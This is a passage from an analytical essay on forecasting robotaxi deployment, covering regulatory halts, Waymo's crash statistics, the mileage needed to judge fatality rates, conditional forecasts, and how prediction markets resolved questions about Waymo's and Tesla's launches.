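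In February 2026 a House subcommittee approved a new SELF DRIVE Act that would raise the exemption cap from 2,500 cars a year to 90,000. The old cap still applied when Zoox received its exemption in July. Even with the higher cap, Zoox would need factories, customers and permission from each state. Waymo's current fleet depends less on the bill because its cars have steering wheels.

In China, national ministries and city governments share control. In August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing allowed Baidu to charge for rides in cars with no staff inside. In December 2025, the industry ministry approved the country's first two Level 3 models, from Changan and BAIC's Arcfox, for use on specified roads in Chongqing and Beijing. Those cars still need a driver ready to take over, so the approvals should not count as driverless deployment. They show that a national ministry can open a market to carmakers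 directly. A ministry could also restrict every company at once, whereas an American state can stop cars only within its borders.

### Putting shocks into a forecast

One way to include shocks is to give each year a chance of a halt. Suppose there is a 15% chance each year that a company's service stops growing for a whole year. The 15% is illustrative. If each year is independent, the chance of at least one such year in five is:

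1 − 0.85^5 = 56%

Suppose also that a company starts with 500,000 rides a week, doubles them in every normal year, and keeps them level in a halted year. (A complete shutdown followed by a return to the old level would have the same effect on the final figure.)

| Halted years out of five | Chance | Weekly rides at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 16 million |
| One | 39% | 8 million |
| Two | 14% | 4 million |
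| Three or more | 3% | 2 million or fewer |

The forecast has two main peaks, at 16 million and 8 million. Its average is 10.8 million, which isn't a possible result in this example. Publishing only the average would hide the most important uncertainty, whether a halt happens.

Real growth rates are also uncertain, which widens each hump. If the 80% interval for growth without a halt extends more than a factor of about 1.5 above and below its median, as it does in most five-year forecasts, the two humps merge into one wide hump. They are more likely to stay separate when a halt can be permanent, as it was for Cruise, because one hump is then at zero.

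Past cases are too few to tell whether 15% is about right. From 2018 to 2026, Cruise was the only leading American developer to stop driverless service for at least a year after an accident. One such year in nine gives a rate of 11%. Counting Uber's nine-month stop raises it to 22%. Argo AI closed in October 2022 because Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it, and including it brings the rate to 33%.

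Counting each company separately gives much lower rates. Waymo, Zoox, Cruise, Argo and Uber together had about 32 years of testing or service in that period, so counting one halt gives a rate of 3% a year, and counting three gives 9%. Even if everyone agreed that there was one halt in nine years, a standard 90% confidence interval would run from under 1% to 43% a year. The chance of a halt within five years would then range from 3% to 94%.

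The cases also differ, since Uber was testing with monitors, Cruise had a small driverless service and a dispute over disclosure, and Argo had no fatal crash. Waymo now has thousands of cars in several states, so one state's order need not stop all of them. But at least half of its rides are in California, and both Cruise and Waymo voluntarily extended a Californian restriction to other states. A full suspension of Waymo in California could therefore reduce the national total of driverless rides far more than Cruise's suspension did, because Waymo now provides most of them.

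The yearly chance is also unlikely to stay constant. If a fleet's mileage doubles, its rate of serious crashes per mile must halve to keep the yearly number the same. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If Waymo drove ten times its present mileage at a fifth of that death rate, about seven people a year would die in crashes involving its cars. Regulators might treat each death as they treated the Cruise accident, or they might come to accept a certain number, as they do with human drivers. The cases since 2018 provide little evidence about which is more likely.

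Smaller shocks can be handled differently because they are common. Waymo issued five recalls in less than a year: the three over freeways and police signals, one for cars moving off too soon near school buses (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), and one for cars failing to stop at flooded lanes (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Waymo's recent growth already includes the effects of most of these problems, so a forecaster who extends that growth and also subtracts for routine recalls would count them twice. A year-long halt needs a separate allowance because Waymo has not had such a halt.

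## Separating technical progress from permission to operate

When a deployment forecast fails, it is often unclear whether the cars were not good enough, officials would not allow them, or nobody would pay for more of them. A simple model treats deployment as the lowest of three limits:

deployment = the lowest of what the technology allows, what the law allows, and what money and supply allow

Suppose a company's cars are good enough for a fleet of 5,000 in some city, but the regulator permits only 1,000 and the company can afford only 3,000. The company runs 1,000, and it still runs 1,000 if its engineers make the cars good enough for a fleet of 10,000. If the regulator then lifts the cap, the fleet grows to 3,000 and stops there for lack of money.

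A count of cars therefore shows only the lowest of the three limits. The other two could be slightly or much higher. New York had no driverless rides in 2026, and it would have had none even if Waymo's cars could drive across Manhattan easily. The city's ride count therefore cannot show whether a forecast that the technology would be ready for New York by 2026 was right.

One way to find what is limiting deployment is to see what happens when a limit is relaxed. Waymo opened in San Diego 18 days after California approved its wider service in August 2026, so the law had probably been delaying its launch there. Three months later, Waymo still reported only a little over half a million rides a week nationally, which suggests that a shortage of cars was limiting it more than a lack of permits.

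The limits on deployment also affect one another. California's DMV stopped Cruise's driverless service in 2023, partly because of a technical fault that led a car to drag a pedestrian and partly because of a dispute over disclosure. GM stopped funding the service later. Whether someone blames regulation or the software will affect whether they conclude that the technology worked. Waymo kept its permits in the same state under the same rules, which makes it hard to blame the law alone.

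The technical limit can also change as a fleet grows, because a car that is good enough for a small fleet may not be good enough for a large one, even with the same software. In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects every tenfold increase in fleet size to turn a new set of rare situations into real problems, such as wet concrete, towed vehicles and utility poles in the middle of the street. If each car drives 60,000 miles a year, a fleet of ten would meet a once-in-a-million-miles event about every 20 months, while Waymo's 4,488 cars would meet it about five times a week.

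Technology and supply are also hard to separate, because staff can make up for weak technology. Brooks concludes that Waymo had too few people on duty to answer its cars' requests during San Francisco's power cut. Either more staff or cars that needed help less often would have kept traffic moving, so the failure belongs under both categories.

### Takeovers and requests for help

Forecasters could more easily separate technical progress from permission to operate if they could measure the technology directly. For years the usual figure was the disengagement rate, which is how often a test car hands control to the person at the wheel or that person takes over. California has required companies testing there to report their disengagements and test miles, and journalists used the reports to rank the companies.

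In the figures for 2019, Baidu drove about 108,000 miles with six disengagements, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo drove 1.45 million miles with 110 disengagements, or one every 13,219 miles. Baidu therefore ranked higher, although Waymo was already giving some rides near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. Six disengagements are also too few to rank Baidu reliably against Waymo. A 95% confidence interval for Baidu runs from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, which includes Waymo's figure.

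The comparison of takeover rates would have been flawed even with more miles. A company can lower its rate by testing on quiet suburban roads, or by telling its monitors to wait longer before they step in, which could make testing more dangerous. Companies also had some freedom to decide which takeovers they had to report. The count doesn't show what would have happened without each takeover, and most takeovers probably did not prevent a crash. The takeover data also end when driverless deployment begins, because there is no longer a monitor in the car to take over.

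Remote assistance is a more useful measure because it continues after the monitor leaves. Brooks calls the human intervention rate the key metric for the coming decade because it will determine whether the services make money. If Waymo's cars went from needing help every 200 miles to every 2,000, that would be good evidence of better technology and would make staffing less of a constraint. But companies seldom publish such rates voluntarily, and California's figures cover only service in that state.

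Even a published rate of requests for remote help would need careful definitions. After the power cut, Waymo said it would update its cars to cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests, but the reduction could come from better judgement or from less caution. The rate would also leave out help given in person. Brooks describes an app through which Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs that remote advisers can't do, such as closing a door that a passenger has left open.

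### Waymo's crash record

Crashes are closer to what the public cares about, and Waymo publishes enough data to compare its cars with human drivers. Its latest study covers crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to June 2026. The rates below are per million miles.

| Crashes that caused | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
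|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag to open in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's crash data come from reports that federal rules require it to file with NHTSA. The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties, including drunk and sleepy drivers. Researchers at Waymo calculated the human crash rate by dividing crashes in police records by miles driven, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They counted crashes regardless of who caused them. Because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, they also adjusted the human injury rate upward.

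The percentage reductions vary between cities largely because human crash rates vary. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco (0.67 versus 6.71) and 65% lower in Los Angeles (0.86 versus 2.49). Waymo's own rates in the two cities were fairly close, but the human rate was much higher in San Francisco. A forecaster who expects the same reduction in a new city is therefore assuming something about that city's drivers as well as about Waymo's cars.

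The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, has checked the record independently. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers took the federal reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, and judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They kept 22% of 736 crashes. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than human drivers had in the same places. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo's own figure.

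IIHS's results varied by city. For all police-reportable crashes, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. Minor crashes seem to have fallen less than serious ones.

IIHS could not do the same for any other company. It identified 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise and ten involving Zoox, but neither company had published the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that the federal database, the only national one, doesn't record miles. Good evidence about Waymo's technology therefore doesn't show whether Tesla or Zoox is ready to expand.

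### Objections to the comparison

Driverless cars often travel with nobody inside who could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimates how much this affects injury rates among cars that have crashed. Someone was hurt in 65.6% of crashes of human-driven cars and 28.1% of crashes of driverless cars. When Jang left out empty cars, the driverless figure rose to 43.8%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

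That 42% can't be subtracted from Waymo's 82%, because Jang measured how bad crashes were, not how often they happened, but the same figures allow a rough correction. If every Waymo car had carried someone and injuries had risen in the same proportion, its injury rate would have been 0.67 × 43.8 ÷ 28.1 = 1.04 per million miles, which is 72% below the human rate. If we also drop the allowance for unreported human crashes, the human rate falls to 2.56 and the reduction to 59%. That last step understates the reduction, since people certainly leave some crashes unreported, yet the difference is still large. Waymo also points out that its airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which airbags opened fell just as much.

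Jang's data also help in judging blame. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about one-eighth as often as they were hit from behind, while human drivers did both equally often. Jang found no sign that driverless cars were causing others to hit them by braking abruptly, which would make this comparison understate their share of the blame. If anything, the driverless cars in rear-end crashes were less likely than human-driven ones to be standing still.

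Other problems are harder to correct. *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026) lists several, including software that changes during a study and danger to other road users when a robotaxi stops unexpectedly. Waymo counts a crash in which somebody hits its stopped car, but not one in which two other drivers swerve around the car and hit each other, because police records of human crashes don't include vehicles that nobody touched. The software objection has weakened, since Waymo drove more than a third of the 271 million miles in the first half of 2026. But because the software keeps changing, older miles are little evidence that the next version will be safe.

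The comparison group is the most contentious choice. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is safer than an equivalent trip with a human driver. For a passenger choosing between Waymo and Uber, the relevant comparison is with Uber's drivers, rather than a group that includes teenagers and drunk drivers. Waymo says there are no public data for that comparison. Having newer cars does not explain Waymo's lower rate of injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an insurance study covering 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models with modern safety features.

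Researchers at Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans retracted a July 2026 analysis comparing Waymo with New York's Uber and Lyft drivers because of discrepancies in the city's data. The analysis had put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times the drivers' rate. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) reported the finding and was later updated to note the retraction.

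Even with correct city data, the comparison would have been unreliable, because Waymo had only three serious crashes. In one of them, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles an hour hit a line of cars at a red light, and one of those cars bumped an empty Waymo (Miller, 2026, *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*). The reported ratio implies that New York's drivers would have had two serious crashes over the same distance, so without the Tesla crash Waymo's rate would have equalled theirs. If the true rates were equal, Waymo would still have three or more serious crashes over that distance about a third of the time by chance.

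Waymo's own study also contains only about three crashes with serious injury or death, but there the human rate implies 58. Three is far too few for chance to explain the difference, and even a cautious interval puts the reduction at 85% or more. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's preliminary record encouraging, but asks for more miles and a comparison with professional drivers.

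### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Deaths are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles may not be enough to establish how safe a fleet is. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier cites a 2016 paper, *Driving to Safety*, in which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. They used the American death rate at the time, 1.09 per 100 million miles.

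If deaths happen independently at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is:

e^(−rn)

Suppose a fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers. The more it drives, the less likely it is to have a clean record. To claim with 95% confidence that a fleet with no deaths is at least as safe as people, n must be large enough to make such luck no more than 5% likely:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) ÷ r = 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 = about 275 million miles

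A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Even a fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. Measuring a fleet's death rate to within about 20% takes roughly 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

Waymo passed 300 million miles in October 2026, but with at least one death on this measure. The speeding Tesla in San Francisco killed someone in another car, in a crash that also involved a Waymo car. Waymo's injury figures include all crashes involving its cars, and a count of deaths made the same way must include this one. If there were no others, Waymo would need 435 million miles, which it would reach around April 2027 at its recent rate of 6 million a week. Another death would push the date back.

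The threshold is approximate. At the more recent American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet with no deaths would reach it after only 250 million miles. The national rate also includes freeways and rural roads, where Waymo does little or no driving. It counts each death once even when a crash involves two vehicles, so the average vehicle is involved in more deaths per mile than the rate suggests. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to report deaths separately.

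On city streets in five warm areas, Waymo's cars are in far fewer injury crashes than the average driver, and none of the known weaknesses in the data comes close to removing the difference. We don't yet know how they compare with a sober professional driver or whether they cause fewer deaths, but the injury evidence makes it unlikely that crash rates on city streets are what keeps Waymo's fleet at 4,488 cars.

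The study's figures could not have predicted the freeway ban because the study excludes freeways. Injuries did not prompt the ban either, since Waymo reported none. *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success* argues that society expects a driver to avoid reckless behaviour even when, by luck, it doesn't cause a crash. Driving between the cones of a closed lane fits that description. Forecasters who assume that a low crash rate will lead to permission overlook part of what regulators consider.

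### Comparing places

Places with different laws seem to offer a natural experiment. If robotaxis flourish where the law allows them and are absent where it doesn't, the law looks decisive. Commercial service has arrived in several sunbelt cities (Walker Smith and Wansley, 2026, *Regulating Robotaxis*). New York's small trial of Waymo's cars ended on 31 March 2026, and Zipper (2026), in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*, sees no sign that the mayor is eager to revive it. City Journal attributes New York's ban mainly to concern about drivers' jobs.

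But Phoenix also has wide, straight streets and almost no snow. If New York legalised driverless cars tomorrow, Waymo might still take years to cope with its winters, double-parked vans and crowds of pedestrians. The gap in rides between the two cities therefore reflects weather and street layout as well as the law. Companies also chose to start where both the roads and the rules were easy, so the two advantages tend to occur together.

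Denver could help separate technical obstacles from legal ones, because it has snow and Waymo opened to the public there in September 2026. If the service runs normally through a few winters, snow will be a less convincing explanation for Waymo's absence from Boston. If snow keeps interrupting the service, Boston's laws may matter less than they seem to. Denver's streets are much easier to drive than Boston's, so this would test only the effect of snow.

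Comparing a city with itself before and after a change in the law avoids most of these problems, because San Diego's weather and streets were the same in July and September. But a company with a fixed number of cars may serve San Diego by moving cars from Phoenix. Rides would then rise in San Diego and fall in Phoenix, and the comparison would exaggerate the law's effect on the national total.

Comparisons between states can also fail when a company responds to one state's restriction by changing its service everywhere. After November's ban in California, Waymo stopped freeway trips in every state where it ran them, so comparing California with other states doesn't give an estimate of the ban's effect.

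### Conditional forecasts

A forecaster who doesn't want to predict whether the law will change can predict what will happen if it does. Suppose two people agree that Waymo can't reach 10,000 driverless rides a week in Boston by the end of 2029 unless Massachusetts legalises the service by the end of 2027.

| | Chance of legalisation | Chance of 10,000 rides if legal | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
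| Ana | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Ben | 60% | 30% | 18% |

Ana and Ben make the same overall forecast, but their conditional forecasts show that Ana trusts the technology and doubts the politicians, while Ben does the reverse. If Massachusetts legalises the service, the number of rides in 2029 will support one view of the technology over the other. If it doesn't, Ana's judgment of the politics will look better, but their disagreement about the technology will remain untested.

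Conditional forecasts therefore never resolve in the places where the law matters most. Asking about many states helps only partly. If three of ten states legalise driverless cars, judges can score only those three forecasts. Those states were probably already the most favourable to driverless cars, so the scores may be a poor guide to how the other seven forecasts would have done.

A conditional forecast also differs from an estimate of the law's effect. Legislators are more likely to vote for driverless cars after several good years in other states. If they do, a high number of rides in Boston would reflect both the vote and the improvement that persuaded them. Ana's 60% applies to a future in which Massachusetts has chosen to legalise, and it might be too high if a court forced the state to do so next month. The condition must also be precise enough to check. RethinkX's forecast was hard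 to check because it counted ten years from an approval it did not clearly define.

### Asking about safety, approval and fleet size separately

Asking separate questions gets an answer to each, whatever happens to the others. In FRI's interview, Mayland questioned whether people with high forecasts had properly considered the manufacturing, capital and regulation that rapid growth would need. A single forecast of market share can't show which of these three doubts was justified.

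Waymo's target is a million rides a week by the end of 2026. If someone had written separate forecasting questions in January about its technical progress and its permission to operate, the answers could have been informative.

| Question for 2026 | Answer so far |
|---|---|
| Will Waymo's injury crash rate on city streets stay at least 50% below the human rate? | Yes, on the record to June |
| Will California approve Waymo's wider service by the end of June? | No, it did so on 14 August |
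| Will Waymo have 8,000 vehicles by the end of the year? | Almost certainly not, with 4,488 in November |
| Will it give a million paid rides a week by then? | Almost certainly not |

Judging from the answers, a shortage of cars probably contributed to the miss, and poor safety on city streets probably didn't. But the answers don't explain why Waymo had so few cars. Waymo couldn't charge Californians for rides in the Ojai until August, so it may have had little reason to build Ojais quickly. If so, slow approval contributed to the small fleet. A fifth question, on how many Ojais Waymo would build before approval, might have helped explain the shortage.

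If there is a 90% chance that the cars are safe enough, a 50% chance of approval and a 60% chance of enough money, multiplying these gives a 27% chance of all three. That is correct only if 60% is the chance of enough money once the cars are safe and approved. Investors may well be more generous at that point, and if the figure is then 80%, the result rises to 36%. A bad crash would lower the result by making both approval and investment less likely.

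### How forecasters explain their misses

Few forecasters break their predictions into parts beforehand, but many do so after the predictions fail. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist and one of the researchers behind FRI's expert panel, describes how political experts defended forecasts that had gone wrong. Some blamed an outside shock that nobody could have expected. Others argued that they had almost been right, as did those who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power and later pointed out that the coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Experts also said that only the timing was off, that the conditions for their forecast had never come about, that the opposite mistake would have been worse, or that politics was too unpredictable for a wrong forecast to mean much.

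Tetlock had asked experts in advance how much different outcomes should change their confidence in their own view of events. Those who turned out to be right usually raised their confidence about as much as they had said they would. Those who turned out to be wrong lowered theirs much less than they had said, and the excuses helped them justify this. The experts rarely said that a correct forecast had nearly been wrong, although close calls must happen in both directions.

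A forecaster who blames an outside shock for a missed forecast may be right, if the event lay outside what the forecast claimed. Someone who predicted in mid-2023 that Cruise would serve a dozen cities by 2025 might blame the October accident, in which a human driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car. Cruise had no control over that driver, but it did control how its own car responded, which was to pull over with the pedestrian underneath. A forecast that the technology was ready for a dozen cities was partly a forecast that its cars would not do such things.

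The shock must also be big enough to explain the forecast's error. If rides double every year, a year without growth can explain a forecast that was too high by a factor of two. Explaining one that was too high by a factor of ten would take more than three such years. The driverless share of American travel is now about thirteen doublings short of the 95% that RethinkX forecast, so no single crash or ban could explain the gap.

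A forecaster who says that only the timing was wrong needs to give a new date. If they move a forecast from 2020 to 2024 and the event happens that year, the defence was reasonable, but if they then move it to 2027 and again to 2031, they were wrong about more than timing. Intermediate steps can test the claim sooner. If a service is only three years late, it should now be at the level originally forecast for three years ago.

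The claim that a forecast was almost right is the hardest defence to judge, because it concerns something that didn't happen. Evidence from before the forecast failed can help. A company that had permits, cars and money, and lost them all to one accident, came closer to meeting its forecast than a company that had only announced a plan.

All of this is easier to check if the forecaster names the excusing events in advance. Mayland partly did this in his pre-mortem, but the "accident" he named is so broad that something would qualify in almost any year. A stricter excusing condition would be that a state bars the largest operator from all driverless service for at least 90 days. The forecaster would also give that event a probability, such as 10%. November's freeway ban would not meet this condition, because Waymo's cars kept running on city streets, so the forecaster could not use the ban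 as an excuse in 2027.

Judges could then check the excuses as well as the forecasts. Someone who makes ten forecasts about ten separate markets, and gives each a 10% chance of such an interruption, should need the excuse about once. If they need it six times, they have badly underestimated how often regulators intervene, which is itself a forecasting error. A long list of excuses also makes a forecast less useful. If there is an 80% chance that at least one of the listed events happens, the forecast applies only one time in five, and readers learn almost nothing about what to expect in the other four.

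## Deciding whether a prediction came true

Whether a forecast is judged to have come true depends on its resolution criteria. These often settle details the headline question leaves open, such as whether selected testers count as the public or whether an employee may be in the car. The same launch can therefore make one forecast come true and another fail, even if their titles are almost the same.

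### Waymo's early riders

Good Judgment ran a vehicle technology contest with the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School from July 2017 to August 2018. Nearly 1,600 people made nearly 12,000 forecasts on 17 questions, nine about electric vehicles and eight about autonomous ones.

| Question on autonomous vehicles | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will Uber settle Waymo's trade secrets case, or lose it, before July 2018? | Yes, in February 2018 |
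| Will the president sign a law before 2018 allowing more exemptions for driverless cars? | No |
| How many times will developers have copied Baidu's driving software on the code site GitHub by 30 March 2018? | Between 2,001 and 3,000 |
| Will Waymo launch a driverless service open to the public before July 2018? | Yes, on 13 March 2018 |
| Will General Motors test an autonomous car in New York City before April 2018? | No |
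| How many crash reports will California's DMV receive in the first half of 2018? | 26 |
| Will Audi sell or lease a car with its Level 3 feature before 20 July 2018? | No |
| How many manufacturers will hold Californian permits for driverless testing on 1 July 2018? | None |

The crowd usually came round to the right answer before a question closed. It failed to do so on two of the 17, and one of those was the question about Waymo's service, on which 370 people made 547 forecasts. (A later page of the contest's report prints 520 and 947, which are the figures for a question about a Tesla factory in China.)

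The crowd's forecast began near 75% because Waymo had just announced driverless testing in Arizona and plans for a service. It fell to about 40% in early December 2017, rose to 50% by the end of the year, and then dropped to 15%. It was still at 15% on 13 March 2018, when Good Judgment resolved the question as yes.

Good Judgment had written in the question's background notes that rides for members of Waymo's Early Rider Program, a group of selected testers, would count. It also allowed a Waymo employee in the car, but not in the driver's seat. Waymo did not open rides with nobody at the wheel to the general public until 8 October 2020, in the Phoenix area. If Good Judgment had required the rides to be open to the public, the answer would have been no, and 15% would have looked like a good forecast.

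It is hard to tell whether the sceptics overlooked the notes or doubted that Waymo would manage even a limited launch. They wrote about legal liability and consumers' distrust, which would hinder a service for everyone more than rides for a few testers, so some of them were probably forecasting the wrong event. Good Judgment also found that almost everyone was more than 80% confident of either yes or no.

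The crowd's other failure had a similar cause. Good Judgment asked how many Model 3 cars Tesla would deliver in the year to July 2018. Forecasters relied heavily on a Bloomberg tracker that estimated how many cars Tesla was making, and they settled on 36,000 to 43,000. Tesla's accounts showed 28,394 deliveries.

### Tesla's passenger-seat monitors

In 2025 Elon Musk promised that Tesla would launch unsupervised robotaxis in Austin that June. Daniel Reeves, who writes a newsletter about AI, opened a market on the launch on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, and gave Tesla until the end of August. The rules in Manifold's *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025) cover the foreseeable cases. A service would not count if it had a backup driver at the wheel or was limited to fixed routes. A service confined to one neighbourhood would count if the neighbourhood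 was big enough for people to need taxis.

Tesla launched on 22 June with an employee in the front passenger seat, which Reeves had not foreseen. He tentatively ruled that the cars were below Level 4 if this monitor had to watch the road with a finger on a kill switch, even if the monitor never pressed it. If a car without the monitor would have hit a child who ran into the road, it needed the monitor, even if no child ran out that summer.

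The market's rules changed and grew over time. In an early copy on Manifold, Reeves was only leaning towards excluding Level 3, but the later rules exclude it outright. By July the market, then called *Will Tesla launch level 4 robotaxis this summer?*, had ten FAQ answers. It eventually had 14, plus seven clarifications dated from November 2025 to February 2026. The title also changed to one about what "we" would conclude, which made the question about a later judgment instead of a launch.

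Some of the clarifications added tests. In November Reeves tentatively proposed that a yes should require the miles Tesla drove with an empty driver's seat to grow roughly exponentially over the following year. This was sensible, because a real launch should lead to a real service, but someone who had bet on yes in July could fairly object that the bet had become harder to win. A trader also asked how long mileage could stay flat before it counted against Tesla, since the company might be waiting for better software.

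Reeves needed several facts that Tesla had not published: whether the monitor's button worked as an emergency brake or only asked the car to pull over, whether remote staff were watching in real time, and how many of the miles included an employee in the driver's seat. Even with those facts, a crash-free record would not have been enough. He puts the human rate at one non-fatal crash every 500,000 miles. A driver with that rate has an 82% chance of covering 100,000 miles without a crash, and a car that crashes five times as often still has a 37% chance.

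Reeves expected the truth to come out if he waited, and some of it did. By May 2026 details were available for all 17 incidents in about 2 million miles of Tesla's robotaxi driving in Austin. In *Teslapologetics* (2026), Reeves judges that the cars were at fault in five or six. He also learned from driverless car companies' letters to Edward Markey, an American senator, that Tesla's remote staff don't watch the robotaxis in real time but can drive a stopped one at up to 10 miles an hour. They had driven a car into a fence in one of the incidents and into a construction barrier in another. But Markey complained that every company had refused to disclose how often its cars need remote help (TheStreet, 2026).

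The evidence made Reeves more favourable to Tesla, and he now placed its newest software, with several caveats, between Level 3 and Level 4. But the market was about what the cars could do by 31 August 2025, and good performance in 2026 might have come from later improvements. In November 2025, Musk had said that Tesla either had solved unsupervised driving or was a few months away from it. Reeves took this as an apparent admission that the cars had not been at Level 4 in August.

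In May 2026, more than eight months after the deadline, Manifold still listed the market as open, with a 9% chance of yes. Reeves had said that he could resolve it as no on 22 June, a year after the launch, if nothing changed. His rules also excluded a yes if monitors were still riding in the cars around that date. They apparently were, because it was not until August that Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported signs that the whole Austin fleet was running without supervision. Under Reeves's rules, the market should therefore resolve as no.

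### One launch, several verdicts

Other people wrote questions about Tesla's plans for 2025, and their answers varied with their rules.

| Question | Employee in the car | Who had to be able to ride | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket: driverless service before July | Allowed, but not in position to take control | The public, not just invited testers | 2% chance of yes on the last day |
| Manifold: launch "as planned" in June | No safety driver | The public, not just a closed testing group | No |
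| Manifold: paid autonomous service in June | Not as a driver | One paying customer | 85% yes |
| Manifold: driverless ride-hailing by December | No human backup at all | Enough people for 10,000 rides | No |
| Good Judgment Open: number of metropolitan areas in December | Allowed in any seat | The paying public | 2 or 3 |

People on Polymarket bet real money on whether Tesla would launch a robotaxi service in June 2025. Shortly before the launch, when the market odds were 14%, Musk called the bet a "money-making opportunity", Electrek reported. Hetzner's *Tesla’s robotaxi service launched last week* (2025) reported that bets had reached $7.2 million by 30 June and that one account had bought 420,000 yes shares at about 12 cents each, or roughly $50,000 in all. Tesla did launch a service that month, but anyone who followed Musk's tip stood to lose. The market's terms, which Accrue reproduces,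 excluded any service restricted to "invite-only testers", and Tesla had hand-picked its first riders, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026).

The judge of Manifold's *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?* (2025) ruled against Tesla after deciding that an employee in the front passenger seat was a safety driver. The judge was unsure whether the cars were at Level 4 and whether the riders were a closed testing group. One trader objected that Tesla had announced only a "pilot launch", so a launch with employees in the cars had gone exactly "as planned". The question's title arguably supports this objection, but its detailed criteria contradict it.

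A third judge was more lenient. Manifold's *Which of these Elon's promises will be true?* (2025) required only one paying customer, nobody in the driver's seat, and software that did most of the driving. The judge resolved the June launch as 85% yes, deducting 15 points for the monitor, so each yes share paid 85% of its full value. That was a reasonable compromise, although the rules gave no reason for deducting 15 points instead of 50.

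Tesla's launch would have counted as a yes on its first day under Good Judgment's 2018 rules for Waymo, which accepted a service limited to selected riders and allowed staff to sit anywhere except the driver's seat. Waymo's 2018 service would have counted as a no under Polymarket's rules. Comparing how quickly the two companies met their forecasts therefore requires applying the same rules to both.

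### "All conditions" in "major cities"

John Carmack, a programmer known for the game *Doom*, and Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programming site Stack Overflow, have bet $10,000 on Level 5 cars, which will go to a charity of the winner's choice. According to Atwood's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, Carmack wins if cars meeting SAE's Level 5 are "commercially available for passenger use in major cities" by 1 January 2030. The car must perform all driving tasks under all conditions, except in natural disasters or emergencies, and the passenger only has to choose a destination. "Major cities" means any of the ten most populous in the United States.

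The two main phrases suggest different tests. Level 5 has no geographic limits, so on a strict reading the cars must work everywhere, and the cities are only where customers must be able to get one. Atwood would then be very likely to win, because no such service exists yet and only three years remain.

Carmack could win on a lenient reading, under which the cars need to handle only the conditions in a large city. Waymo already serves Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Diego, all among the ten largest US cities. It would have to resume freeway service and handle flooded streets, but it would rarely encounter snow in Phoenix. The strict reading fits the text better, because the bet names the SAE standard, under which a car that works only in Phoenix counts only as Level 4.

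A discussion thread on Atwood's site, also called *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* (2025), shows how easily people confuse the two readings. In it, a ChatGPT summary from June 2025 favours Atwood but suggests that momentum could shift to Carmack if driverless services reach more cities and handle bad weather by 2027. Better handling of bad weather would help Carmack on either reading, but adding cities to a Level 4 service would do little for him on the strict one.

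The exceptions could also be hard to interpret. A hurricane is clearly a natural disaster, but a street that floods in an ordinary thunderstorm may not be. After the fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, more than a dozen Waymo cars ran out of charge in gridlock and needed towing (Juurikas, 2026, *Robotaxi Report #6*). If a crowded holiday counts as an emergency, "all conditions" covers much less than it seems to.

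The bet sets no minimum number of cars and no maximum price. It is also unclear how many cities are needed. "Any of the top 10" suggests that one is enough, but the plural "cities" suggests at least two, and if all ten were required, the result would depend on New York's law. The lack of a steering wheel wouldn't settle a car's level of automation. Roy (2026) reported in *Analysis-Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla’s Cybercab robotaxi service* that Tesla began giving rides in its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, in September 2026. The Cybercab is still a Level 4 car if it can work only inside Tesla's service area.

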